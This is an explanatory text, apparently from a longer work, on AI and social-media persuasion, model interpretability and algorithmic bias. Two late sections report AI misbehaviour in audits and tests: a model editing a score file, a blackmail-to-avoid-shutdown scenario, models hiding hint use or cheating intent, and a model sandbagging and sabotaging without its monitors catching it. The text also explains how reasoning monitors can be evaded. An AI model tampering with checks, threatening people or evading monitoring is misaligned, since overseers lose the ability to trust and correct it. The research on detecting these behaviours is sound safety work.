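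The experiment became notorious mainly because Facebook had not asked users for permission. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out, though as a private company it was not obliged to. The episode supports a different part of Chollet's case, since it shows that Facebook could experiment on hundreds of thousands of people without their noticing.

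Personalised persuasion seemed to work better. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had promoted his company's supposed success in swaying voters through their psychological weaknesses. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar idea with advertisements for ordinary products. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, but it did let them select by what people had "liked", and those who liked the television series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted.

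In the largest of their three experiments, Matz and colleagues showed advertisements for a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women. Some advertisements were designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and each kind went to both groups. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, though no more likely to click. In another experiment, matching raised the odds of installing a crossword app by 31%, mostly among people who preferred the familiar to the new. In the third, a message written for introverts raised the odds of installing a puzzle game by 15%.

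The 54% increase came from very few purchases. The matching advertisements led to about 15 purchases for every 100,000 women they reached, and the others led to about 10, a difference of one purchase for every 19,000 women. That may be well worth the cost to a retailer, but it shows only that a few people who might have bought a lipstick anyway did so. It doesn't show that the advertisements changed what anyone believes.

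Even that result is uncertain. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the experiments did not adequately control for other differences between the groups. Facebook's software selects who within an audience sees each advertisement, so the people who saw the matching versions may already have been more likely to buy. It would be surprising if this explained all three results, but only a properly randomised test could rule it out.

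### The reply that minds are hard to change

Political scientists had better evidence about votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. In most of these experiments, a campaign used letters, phone calls, advertisements or visits to contact some voters and not others. Researchers then compared how the two groups voted or said they would vote.

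In general elections, campaign contact during the last two months had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaigns persuaded about one in 800 voters they contacted, which they regarded as practically zero. Contact many months before the election often seemed to work, but the effects faded. In one case, television advertising moved voters by more than 5 points at first but had no detectable effect later.

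They attributed the result to what voters already know. By the end of a campaign, most people have heard the main arguments from both sides, and they can learn most of what they want to know about a candidate from the party label. In votes without party labels, such as those on ballot measures, contact moved people by about 3 points on average.

This was the strongest evidence available in 2018 against the assumption that people are easily moved, but it does not refute Chollet completely. The experiments tested a few letters or conversations rather than years of selected news, and only two of the estimates for the last two months came from online advertising. If voters resist persuasion because they hear both sides, a feed might overcome their resistance by hiding one side. This could work only on people who got nearly all their political information from the feed, and few people did.

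One exception in the research is much like Chollet's loop. Working America, the group that ran the door-to-door campaigns, used early experiments to find which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017). Measuring responses and adjusting can work, then, even where the average message has no effect. However, it worked only in some elections and took a large, expensive organisation. A social network can run far more experiments at much lower cost, which is the best reason to take Chollet's argument seriously despite the small average effects.

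*AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You*, a simpler reply from the website Mind Matters, compares social networks with supermarkets. It says that supermarkets use lighting and confusing layouts to make customers spend more, yet nobody panics about them and anyone can shop elsewhere. People can also close an app, but supermarkets keep using these layouts because they expect them to work on many customers. And unlike a social network, a supermarket doesn't rearrange its shelves for each person.

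### The experiments of 2020

Meta, Facebook's parent company, allowed a much more direct test around the 2020 US election by letting outside academics change the feeds of consenting users. The first three experiments appeared in 2023. According to a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, over three months the changes greatly affected what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but did not notably affect their political attitudes.

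One experiment replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first, a remedy some critics had proposed. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers tested whether this would make people less polarised on political issues. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people given this feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

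Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran the test closest to one of Chollet's five routes, in which a feed favours posts that support one view. They showed people about a third less content from sources that shared their politics and found no measurable change in their attitudes. Another team removed political advertisements from the feeds of users, including 25,925 on Instagram, for the six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

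These experiments are strong evidence that adjusting a feed for a few months does not quickly change people's politics, but weaker evidence about the effects of using one for ten years. The participants had used Facebook's algorithmic feed long before the experiments began, and may have kept opinions they formed while using it. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, so the feed used for comparison was not entirely normal. None of the experiments tested the case that frightened Chollet most, in which a company deliberately optimises its feed to change opinions.

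A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that turning on an algorithmic feed can have effects that turning it off does not reverse. Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If the same is true of other platforms, Meta's experiments could have found no effect even if its feed had already influenced people.

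Audits of what these systems recommend, and to whom, have also had mixed results. Twitter's own researchers compared its algorithmic feed with a chronological one across millions of accounts, and reported in 2021 that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. But an audit of this kind measures what people see, not whether it changes them. On YouTube, Annie Chen and colleagues followed the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that recommendations seldom led people to extremist channels unless they already subscribed to similar ones. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so this finding does not show that critics of the older system were wrong.

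There is clear evidence that feeds affect how long people stay on a platform and what they read there, but much weaker evidence that they change political beliefs. Chollet did not separate these effects when he wrote of hijacking people's "beliefs and behavior".

### Machines that argue

A feed can only choose among things that other people have written, and it cannot answer a reader's objections. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that targeted messages used to require someone to profile each person and write to suit them, and that the messages allowed no dialogue. Chatbots remove both limits, and they can write the made-to-order arguments that Chollet expected.

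In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages suited to people's psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages influenced people more than messages ChatGPT had not personalised.

The largest tests involve conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the views of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The most persuasive arrangement moved ratings by nearly 16 points on average, and more than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

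Personalisation, which had made Cambridge Analytica famous, mattered little, adding less than a point on average. Training models to persuade raised their effect by up to 51%, and instructing them to use better tactics raised it by up to 27%. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to make more factual claims in each conversation, and those claims became less accurate. Chollet was therefore right that optimising a program for persuasion would make it more persuasive, but the gain came more from giving everyone many claims, some of them false, than from finding each person's weaknesses.

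A shift of 16 points on a scale does not mean winning 16% of the votes. The participants had agreed to take part, read the replies carefully, and heard from no opponent. Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion works under roughly these conditions, but that its effect then fades. To influence an election, a chatbot would first have to get people to talk to it, and then compete with everything else they heard.

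A preprint from the same group, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), weakens the objection that these effects change only what people say, not what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. But people may give to a charity they already like, so this is still not evidence that a chatbot can turn a voter against her party.

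Chatbots meet some of Chollet's four conditions better than feeds do. They learn a good deal about their users, and many people spend hours with them. But a chatbot cannot arrange for a user's friends to disapprove of her, and a company that charges for subscriptions has less reason to waste her time than one that sells advertising.

### Why Russell used the same example

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI*, Russell gave social media as an existing case of machines pursuing a badly chosen objective. He wrote that social media algorithms learn to increase clicks "by manipulating human preferences", with disastrous results for democracy. The sceptics had presented manipulation as a reason to worry less about superintelligence, but Russell saw it as an early example of the same problem.

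An algorithm could learn to change people without anyone intending it. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of the calm news stories she sees and 30% of the angry ones, but after seeing 20 angry stories she comes to like them and clicks on 80% from then on. An algorithm that always picks the story she is most likely to click next will show her only calm ones and get 50 clicks from 100 stories. An algorithm that maximises total clicks over all 100 stories will show her only angry ones and get 70 clicks, 6 from the first 20 stories and 64 from the other 80. The second algorithm gets more clicks by making her more likely to click, although its objective includes nothing about anger or politics.

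The danger in this example depends on the algorithm looking ahead, as it did for the agent that disabled its off-switch. Many feeds of the 2010s mainly predicted how people would react to each post, which is closer to the first algorithm. They could still encourage a habit by accident, without learning to create one. Russell's description was a plausible warning about what such systems would learn if companies optimised them for long-term engagement. But it went well beyond the evidence as an account of what feeds had already done to democracy, and the experiments of 2020 make that account look less likely.

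His example is stronger as evidence about choosing objectives. In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that started conversations, hoping this would be better for users than passive scrolling. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's own researchers had found that the new objective rewarded outrage, because angry posts start a lot of conversations. Changing the objective was ordinary engineering, as LeCun had said, but the new objective was wrong too. OpenAI had a similar problem with a chatbot in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

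The system did not resist correction in either case, so the examples do not support the rest of Russell's argument. It is also debatable whether Facebook's objective was a mistake from the company's point of view. Simon DeDeo, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nautilus that Facebook was "designed to make money", and clicks served that purpose well. Russell worried about machines that do something their owners did not want, whereas Chollet worried mainly about machines that do to other people exactly what their owners want. Solving Russell's problem would make the machines Chollet worried about more effective.

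### Letting users choose the goal

As a remedy, Chollet proposed that every widely used feed should let users set the algorithm's goal, such as learning more about a subject. The feed should also explain what it is optimising and how this affects what they see. It should always display how long they have spent on it, and try to get them to leave once they reach a daily limit they have set.

Platforms have adopted the least demanding parts of Chollet's proposals. In 2018, Facebook and Instagram began offering a record of time spent and an optional daily reminder, but their feeds are not designed to make people leave. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations and to offer at least one version that does not rely on a profile of the user. This lets people turn personalisation off, whereas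 Chollet wanted them to be able to use it for their own purposes. The social network Bluesky comes closer to this by letting users choose feeds built by others or make their own.

Disclosing manipulation may not do much by itself. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies in which a pop-up told people that a political advertisement might be aimed at their personality. The targeted advertisements were still more persuasive than untargeted ones. Turning the algorithm off did not work well either, since the chronological feeds of 2020 showed people more untrustworthy content and left their attitudes unchanged.

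Changing what the algorithm favours has shown more promise. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,250 consenting users during the 2024 US election campaign. After ten days of seeing fewer posts hostile to the other party, people felt about 2 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, and nobody knows how long it lasts. But the researchers did not need X's cooperation, which matters because a platform that earns money from advertising has little reason to adopt a remedy that reduces the time people spend on it, as the chronological feed did. Chollet's fourth condition implies that the companies whose feeds are most dangerous will be the least willing to hand over control of them.

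## Systems whose decisions cannot be explained

Chollet wanted every feed to explain how its goal affected what people saw. Other critics wanted explanations from programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a hospital bed. Marcus listed the opacity of deep networks among the limits of deep learning, and many who thought superintelligence was remote said this opacity was a better thing to worry about. It should have worried both camps, because people may miss a harmful error in a program they can't understand today, and might be unable to tell what a far more capable program was trying to do.

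### One refused loan

The sociologist Jenna Burrell argued in 2016 that algorithms are opaque for three reasons, which need different remedies. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them: a company or government may keep a system secret, the people it affects may lack the technical knowledge to read it, or its calculations may be too complex for people to follow.

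Suppose a bank gives each applicant 600 points, subtracts 40 for every late payment and 2 for every percentage point of income spent on debts, and lends to anyone with at least 500 left. A woman with two late payments who spends 30% of her income on debts gets 460 (600 − 80 − 60), so the bank refuses her. If the bank keeps the formula secret, she needs a law or an auditor to make the bank disclose it. If the bank publishes it as computer code that she can't read, a programmer can tell her exactly why the bank refused her. She would have got the loan with one fewer late payment, or by spending only 10% of her income on debts.

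If the bank instead uses a deep network with millions of weights, it could publish every weight and pay for an expert to advise her, and the expert still couldn't tell her why the bank refused her. She needs the bank to use a simpler model or a method of explaining the complicated one. An explanation of the points formula can be exact, but a short explanation of the network leaves out nearly everything and may be wrong.

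Disclosing a formula also makes it easier to game. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which makes them no more able to repay.

### Explanations after the fact

In the late 2010s, developers who wanted to understand a model's decisions could build one simple enough to read, such as a points formula or a short list of if-then rules. If they already had a complicated model, they could use a second program to explain it.

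The best known of these programs was LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain one prediction at a time. For the refused loan, LIME would make many altered copies of the application, leaving out a late payment in one and a debt in another, and record the network's prediction for each. It would then look for a short formula g that imitates the network f on these copies, by making this sum as small as possible:

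Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. An error of 0.2 adds 0.036 to the sum for a similar copy with a weight of 0.9, but only 0.004 for a very different copy with a weight of 0.1. The formula therefore describes how the network treats applications like this one. It may be quite wrong about other applicants, for whom late payments might hardly matter.

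Ribeiro and his co-authors tried LIME on a program that classified posts from online discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94% accurate on the usual test, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. On ordinary web pages on the same subjects, it was only 57.3% accurate, little better than chance. A second version, trained without many of these misleading words, scored lower on the usual test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69%). A developer who went by test accuracy would have chosen the first version, but most people with no training in machine learning could pick the better one after reading the explanations.

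In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its answers to 27 graduate students, then showed them LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have grown suspicious because they answered the same questions twice. Reliance on snow is also an unusually easy flaw to recognise once someone points it out.

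### Maps that ignored the network

Researchers usually explained an image classifier's decision with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel, how much a small change would alter the network's score for a label. Other kinds modify this calculation to produce a cleaner map, and researchers often judged them by whether the map looked sensible.

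Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a better test. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. They randomised networks one layer at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. The simple map and one called GradCAM both changed. Two popular alternatives, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps for a randomised network as for a trained one.

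Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new pictures, yet some of the maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They compared the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network at all. People had found the maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird".

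*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed, so its failure on the original test depended partly on the pictures. But according to the paper, nobody generally knows what a correct map would look like. Researchers still use the randomisation test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of map. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that it explains the decision.

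### Rudin's rule and Lipton's warning

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought that explaining complicated models was the wrong goal for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that an explanation of a complicated model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and there is no way to know which people those are.

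Even an explanation that always matches the model's predictions can give the wrong reason for them. If people in one neighbourhood make more late payments, a formula based on addresses might predict a bank's refusals very well, even if the bank never looks at addresses. Rudin also showed two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog that looked essentially the same, although one explained why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute.

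The usual reply was that complicated models are more accurate. Rudin called this a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as a credit history. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the methods she compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of method did. She also cited a model with three readable rules that was as accurate as a secret risk score used by American courts.

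*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) records Cynthia Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Her evidence makes the rule reasonable for loans. It is harder to apply to photographs and of little use for conversation, since nobody has written a short list of rules that does what a chatbot does. Proving that no good simple model exists may also be impossible, so in practice the rule would come close to banning black boxes for these decisions.

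Lipton warned that people who demand interpretable models often mean different things. They may want a model that a person could work through by hand, one in which each part has an obvious meaning, or a training method with provable properties. A points formula with 5,000 entries has readable parts, but no applicant could work through it, and a small network might be easier to follow. Readable parts can also mislead. Lipton noted that a model may link vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether it also includes factors such as old age.

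He added that people have none of these kinds of transparency. A loan officer can't describe what her brain did to reach a decision, and gives her reasons afterwards. This weakens any demand that machines be perfectly transparent, but it doesn't refute Rudin, who agreed that the meaning of "interpretable" depends on the subject. Her argument depends only on some models being much easier to check than others for a particular decision.

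### Answers without a theory

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, wanted people to also worry about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, 2019). He called the problem "intellectual debt" (Berkman Klein Center, *Intellectual Debt*, 2019). He wrote that people run up this debt when they accept answers that work without trying to find out why.

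Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and Zittrain didn't think they should have waited. Trials can show that a drug works without showing how, and a bank can likewise test a model on the records of past borrowers. Such tests are less reliable when new cases differ from the ones tested. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave those with asthma a lower risk. In the records, fewer asthma patients had died because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have sent away asthma patients who needed that treatment to survive.

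Zittrain's other example involves no machine learning. In 2011, a biologist found two booksellers on Amazon asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an unremarkable book about flies. One repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Together, these rules raised prices about 27% each round, doubling them about every three rounds. Each rule is simple, but explaining every system separately, as Rudin's rule would require, doesn't explain how the systems will interact.

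### What the law can require

Laws have had the most effect on secrecy. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, which gives them an incentive to use models they can understand. Lipton reports that FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, cited interpretability when it chose a fairly simple statistical formula.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether that meant a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, where a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court said the customer could demand an intelligible account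 of how the check had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the secret to a court or regulator, which would decide how much the customer could see.

The ruling offers a remedy for secrecy and lack of technical knowledge, but it can't ensure that a short explanation of a complicated network is true. Lipton had already asked in 2016 how anyone would prove that an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing". *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) predicts that opacity will remain one of the main obstacles for people trying to prove in court that an AI system harmed them. Regulators may also have more to read than they can manage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends Burrell's division to government, cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which has more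 than 1,250 AI medical devices to oversee.

### Looking inside a language model

A borrower who is refused a loan needs an explanation of one decision. Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only while it is weak, is a harder problem because people could not infer the system's aims from its good behaviour. They would have to find those aims inside the system and work out what it would do in situations that have never occurred.

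The most ambitious recent attempt comes from Anthropic. In a language model, each piece of text has a long list of numbers, which the layers update one after another until the final version determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the list at a middle layer, h, affects the final list, at that point in the text and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

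J = average of ∂h(final) ÷ ∂h(middle)

The Jacobian lens multiplies the middle list by J, then converts the result into words as the model normally does. This produces a ranking of words that the model is disposed to use now or later. The simplest saliency maps also use derivatives, but each describes one picture. The Jacobian lens averages over many texts to find what an internal pattern generally leads the model to say.

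Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether these words affect the model's answer. Researchers asked the model Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered 8. Partway through Claude's calculation, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This is better evidence than any saliency map offered in 2018, because the researchers changed the supposed reason and the answer changed to match.

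The lens has also exposed misconduct. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead edited the file containing the score. As it typed the false numbers, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it was still reading the emails. After the researchers suppressed those patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. The suppression could have had side effects, so the result doesn't prove that Claude behaved well only because it recognised a test. But it does give a reason to distrust good behaviour in tests, and Bostrom's argument relies on that weakness.

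Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so outsiders can check the basic method. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it shows mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. According to Anthropic, the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. An auditor who finds "manipulation" among the words has something to investigate, but learns much less from not finding it, since a plan might involve concepts the lens can't detect. A list of words also can't yet give a borrower the kind of exact answer that the points formula gives.

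### Reading what a model writes

Aims are easier to look for in reasoning models, because these models write out their working before they answer. After the attack on Hugging Face, the outside investigators studied the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. In a mid-2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports.

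Two experiments from earlier that year show why. Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI found that a model that cheated on programming tasks often wrote openly that it meant to. When the company penalised the model for writing this, it kept cheating but stopped writing that it would. Developers can therefore ruin this source of evidence by training a model to make its reasoning look good.

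GPT-6 Astra made the problem worse. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without OpenAI's monitors catching it. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

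OpenAI stressed that most of these results came from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop may mean only that the reasoning revealed less, not that the model behaved better. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond written reasoning, and tools like the Jacobian lens are an obvious candidate.

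Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety researchers were alarmed mainly by the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Companies that followed such a standard would give up a more efficient design so that people could still read their models' reasoning. Rudin had met the same obstacle with much simpler programs. Companies that sell predictions could lose their profits if customers switched to a formula anyone can read, and she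 saw no solution except policy.

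## Biased decisions and what can be done about them

A formula that everyone can read may still treat some people worse than others. But in most of the cases that critics raised in the late 2010s, the program had learned an unfair rule in training, without anyone having written it. This can happen when the training data include too few people from some groups, when developers have the program predict a convenient stand-in for what they care about, or when the "correct" answers it learns from record earlier unfair decisions.

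### Too few dark faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people in photographs as male or female. The usual collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned people. Even in one that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, nearly 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and had a dermatologist determine each person's skin type.

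The programs classified about 88% to 94% of the photographs correctly. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Those women made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each program's errors. A company could have hidden this disparity by publishing only its program's overall accuracy.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also analyzed the South African portraits separately, because their quality was consistent. In that group, Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, so image quality can't be the whole explanation. Unrepresentative training data is the most likely explanation, but Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't confirm it because the companies did not disclose their training data.

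Guessing gender is also a different task from recognising a particular person, which is what the police use such software for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition programs in 2019 and found that many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two black or two Asian people as two white people.

### Costs in place of illness

American health systems use commercial programs to choose which patients with complex needs should get extra help. Illness is hard to express as a single number, so one widely used program predicted the cost of each patient's care instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with patients' medical records. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the records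 covered 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients. Among those the program rated very high-risk, black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores.

The program predicted costs equally well for both groups. But black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients who were just as ill. Suppose two women are equally sick, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $7,000 because she has trouble getting to a doctor. A program that predicts both figures perfectly will offer extra help to the first woman before the second. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

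Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, and using more information could have made it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) makes this argument about stand-ins in general. For example, living far from a hospital may reduce a patient's medical costs while making her, if anything, sicker. A program that takes distance into account will then predict costs more accurately but medical need less accurately.

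### Arrests in place of crimes

COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to offend again. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the ratings of 7,214 defendants with whether the police arrested them for a new crime within two years. It counted a rating of 5 or more as higher risk.

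Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company checked how often its ratings turned out to be right. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of the black defendants rated higher risk were arrested again, as were 59% of the white defendants with that rating. A judge could therefore take the rating to mean about the same thing for either group.

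In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake that both sides had overlooked. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for a full two years, but kept those among them who had a new arrest. This left 998 too many repeat offenders in the data and raised the two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. ProPublica's main finding still holds because it compares error rates calculated separately for people with and without a new arrest, and those rates hardly changed. The mistake inflated Northpointe's figures of 63% and 59%, since the extra repeat offenders made high ratings look right more often.

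Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that American police had recently solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the data would miss many people who offended again. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A program that learns from those records will rate the first group as more dangerous, and its predictions will look accurate to anyone who checks them against arrests.

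A program trained on arrest records partly learns how the police behave, because an arrest is a decision by the police. Employers' decisions can cause the same problem. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating job applicants. The program had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

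### Two tests of fairness that conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about their percentages. Chouldechova showed why, using a formula that holds for any program that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and Northpointe wanted it to be equal for both races. ProPublica looked at the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high-risk, and the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom it rates low-risk.

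Suppose a program has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated high-risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
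| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

People with a high rating are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high rating if they belong to the first group. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Barenstein's correction lowers the overall rate, but the conflict between these measures remains as long as the two groups' rates differ.

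At least one measure has to differ between the groups, and Chouldechova worked through the options. Keeping PPV equal while lowering black defendants' false-positive rate to that of white defendants would mean rating about 70% of black reoffenders as low-risk, up from 28%. A court could instead use a different cutoff for each group and let PPV differ, which she thought might be preferable in some cases. In the example, if both groups had false-positive and false-negative rates of 40%, the second group would have 280 false alarms and 180 correct ones. A high rating would then mean a 60% chance of reoffending in one group and a 39% chance in the other. Judges would have to interpret the same rating differently by race, and setting cutoffs by race would face serious legal objections in the United States.

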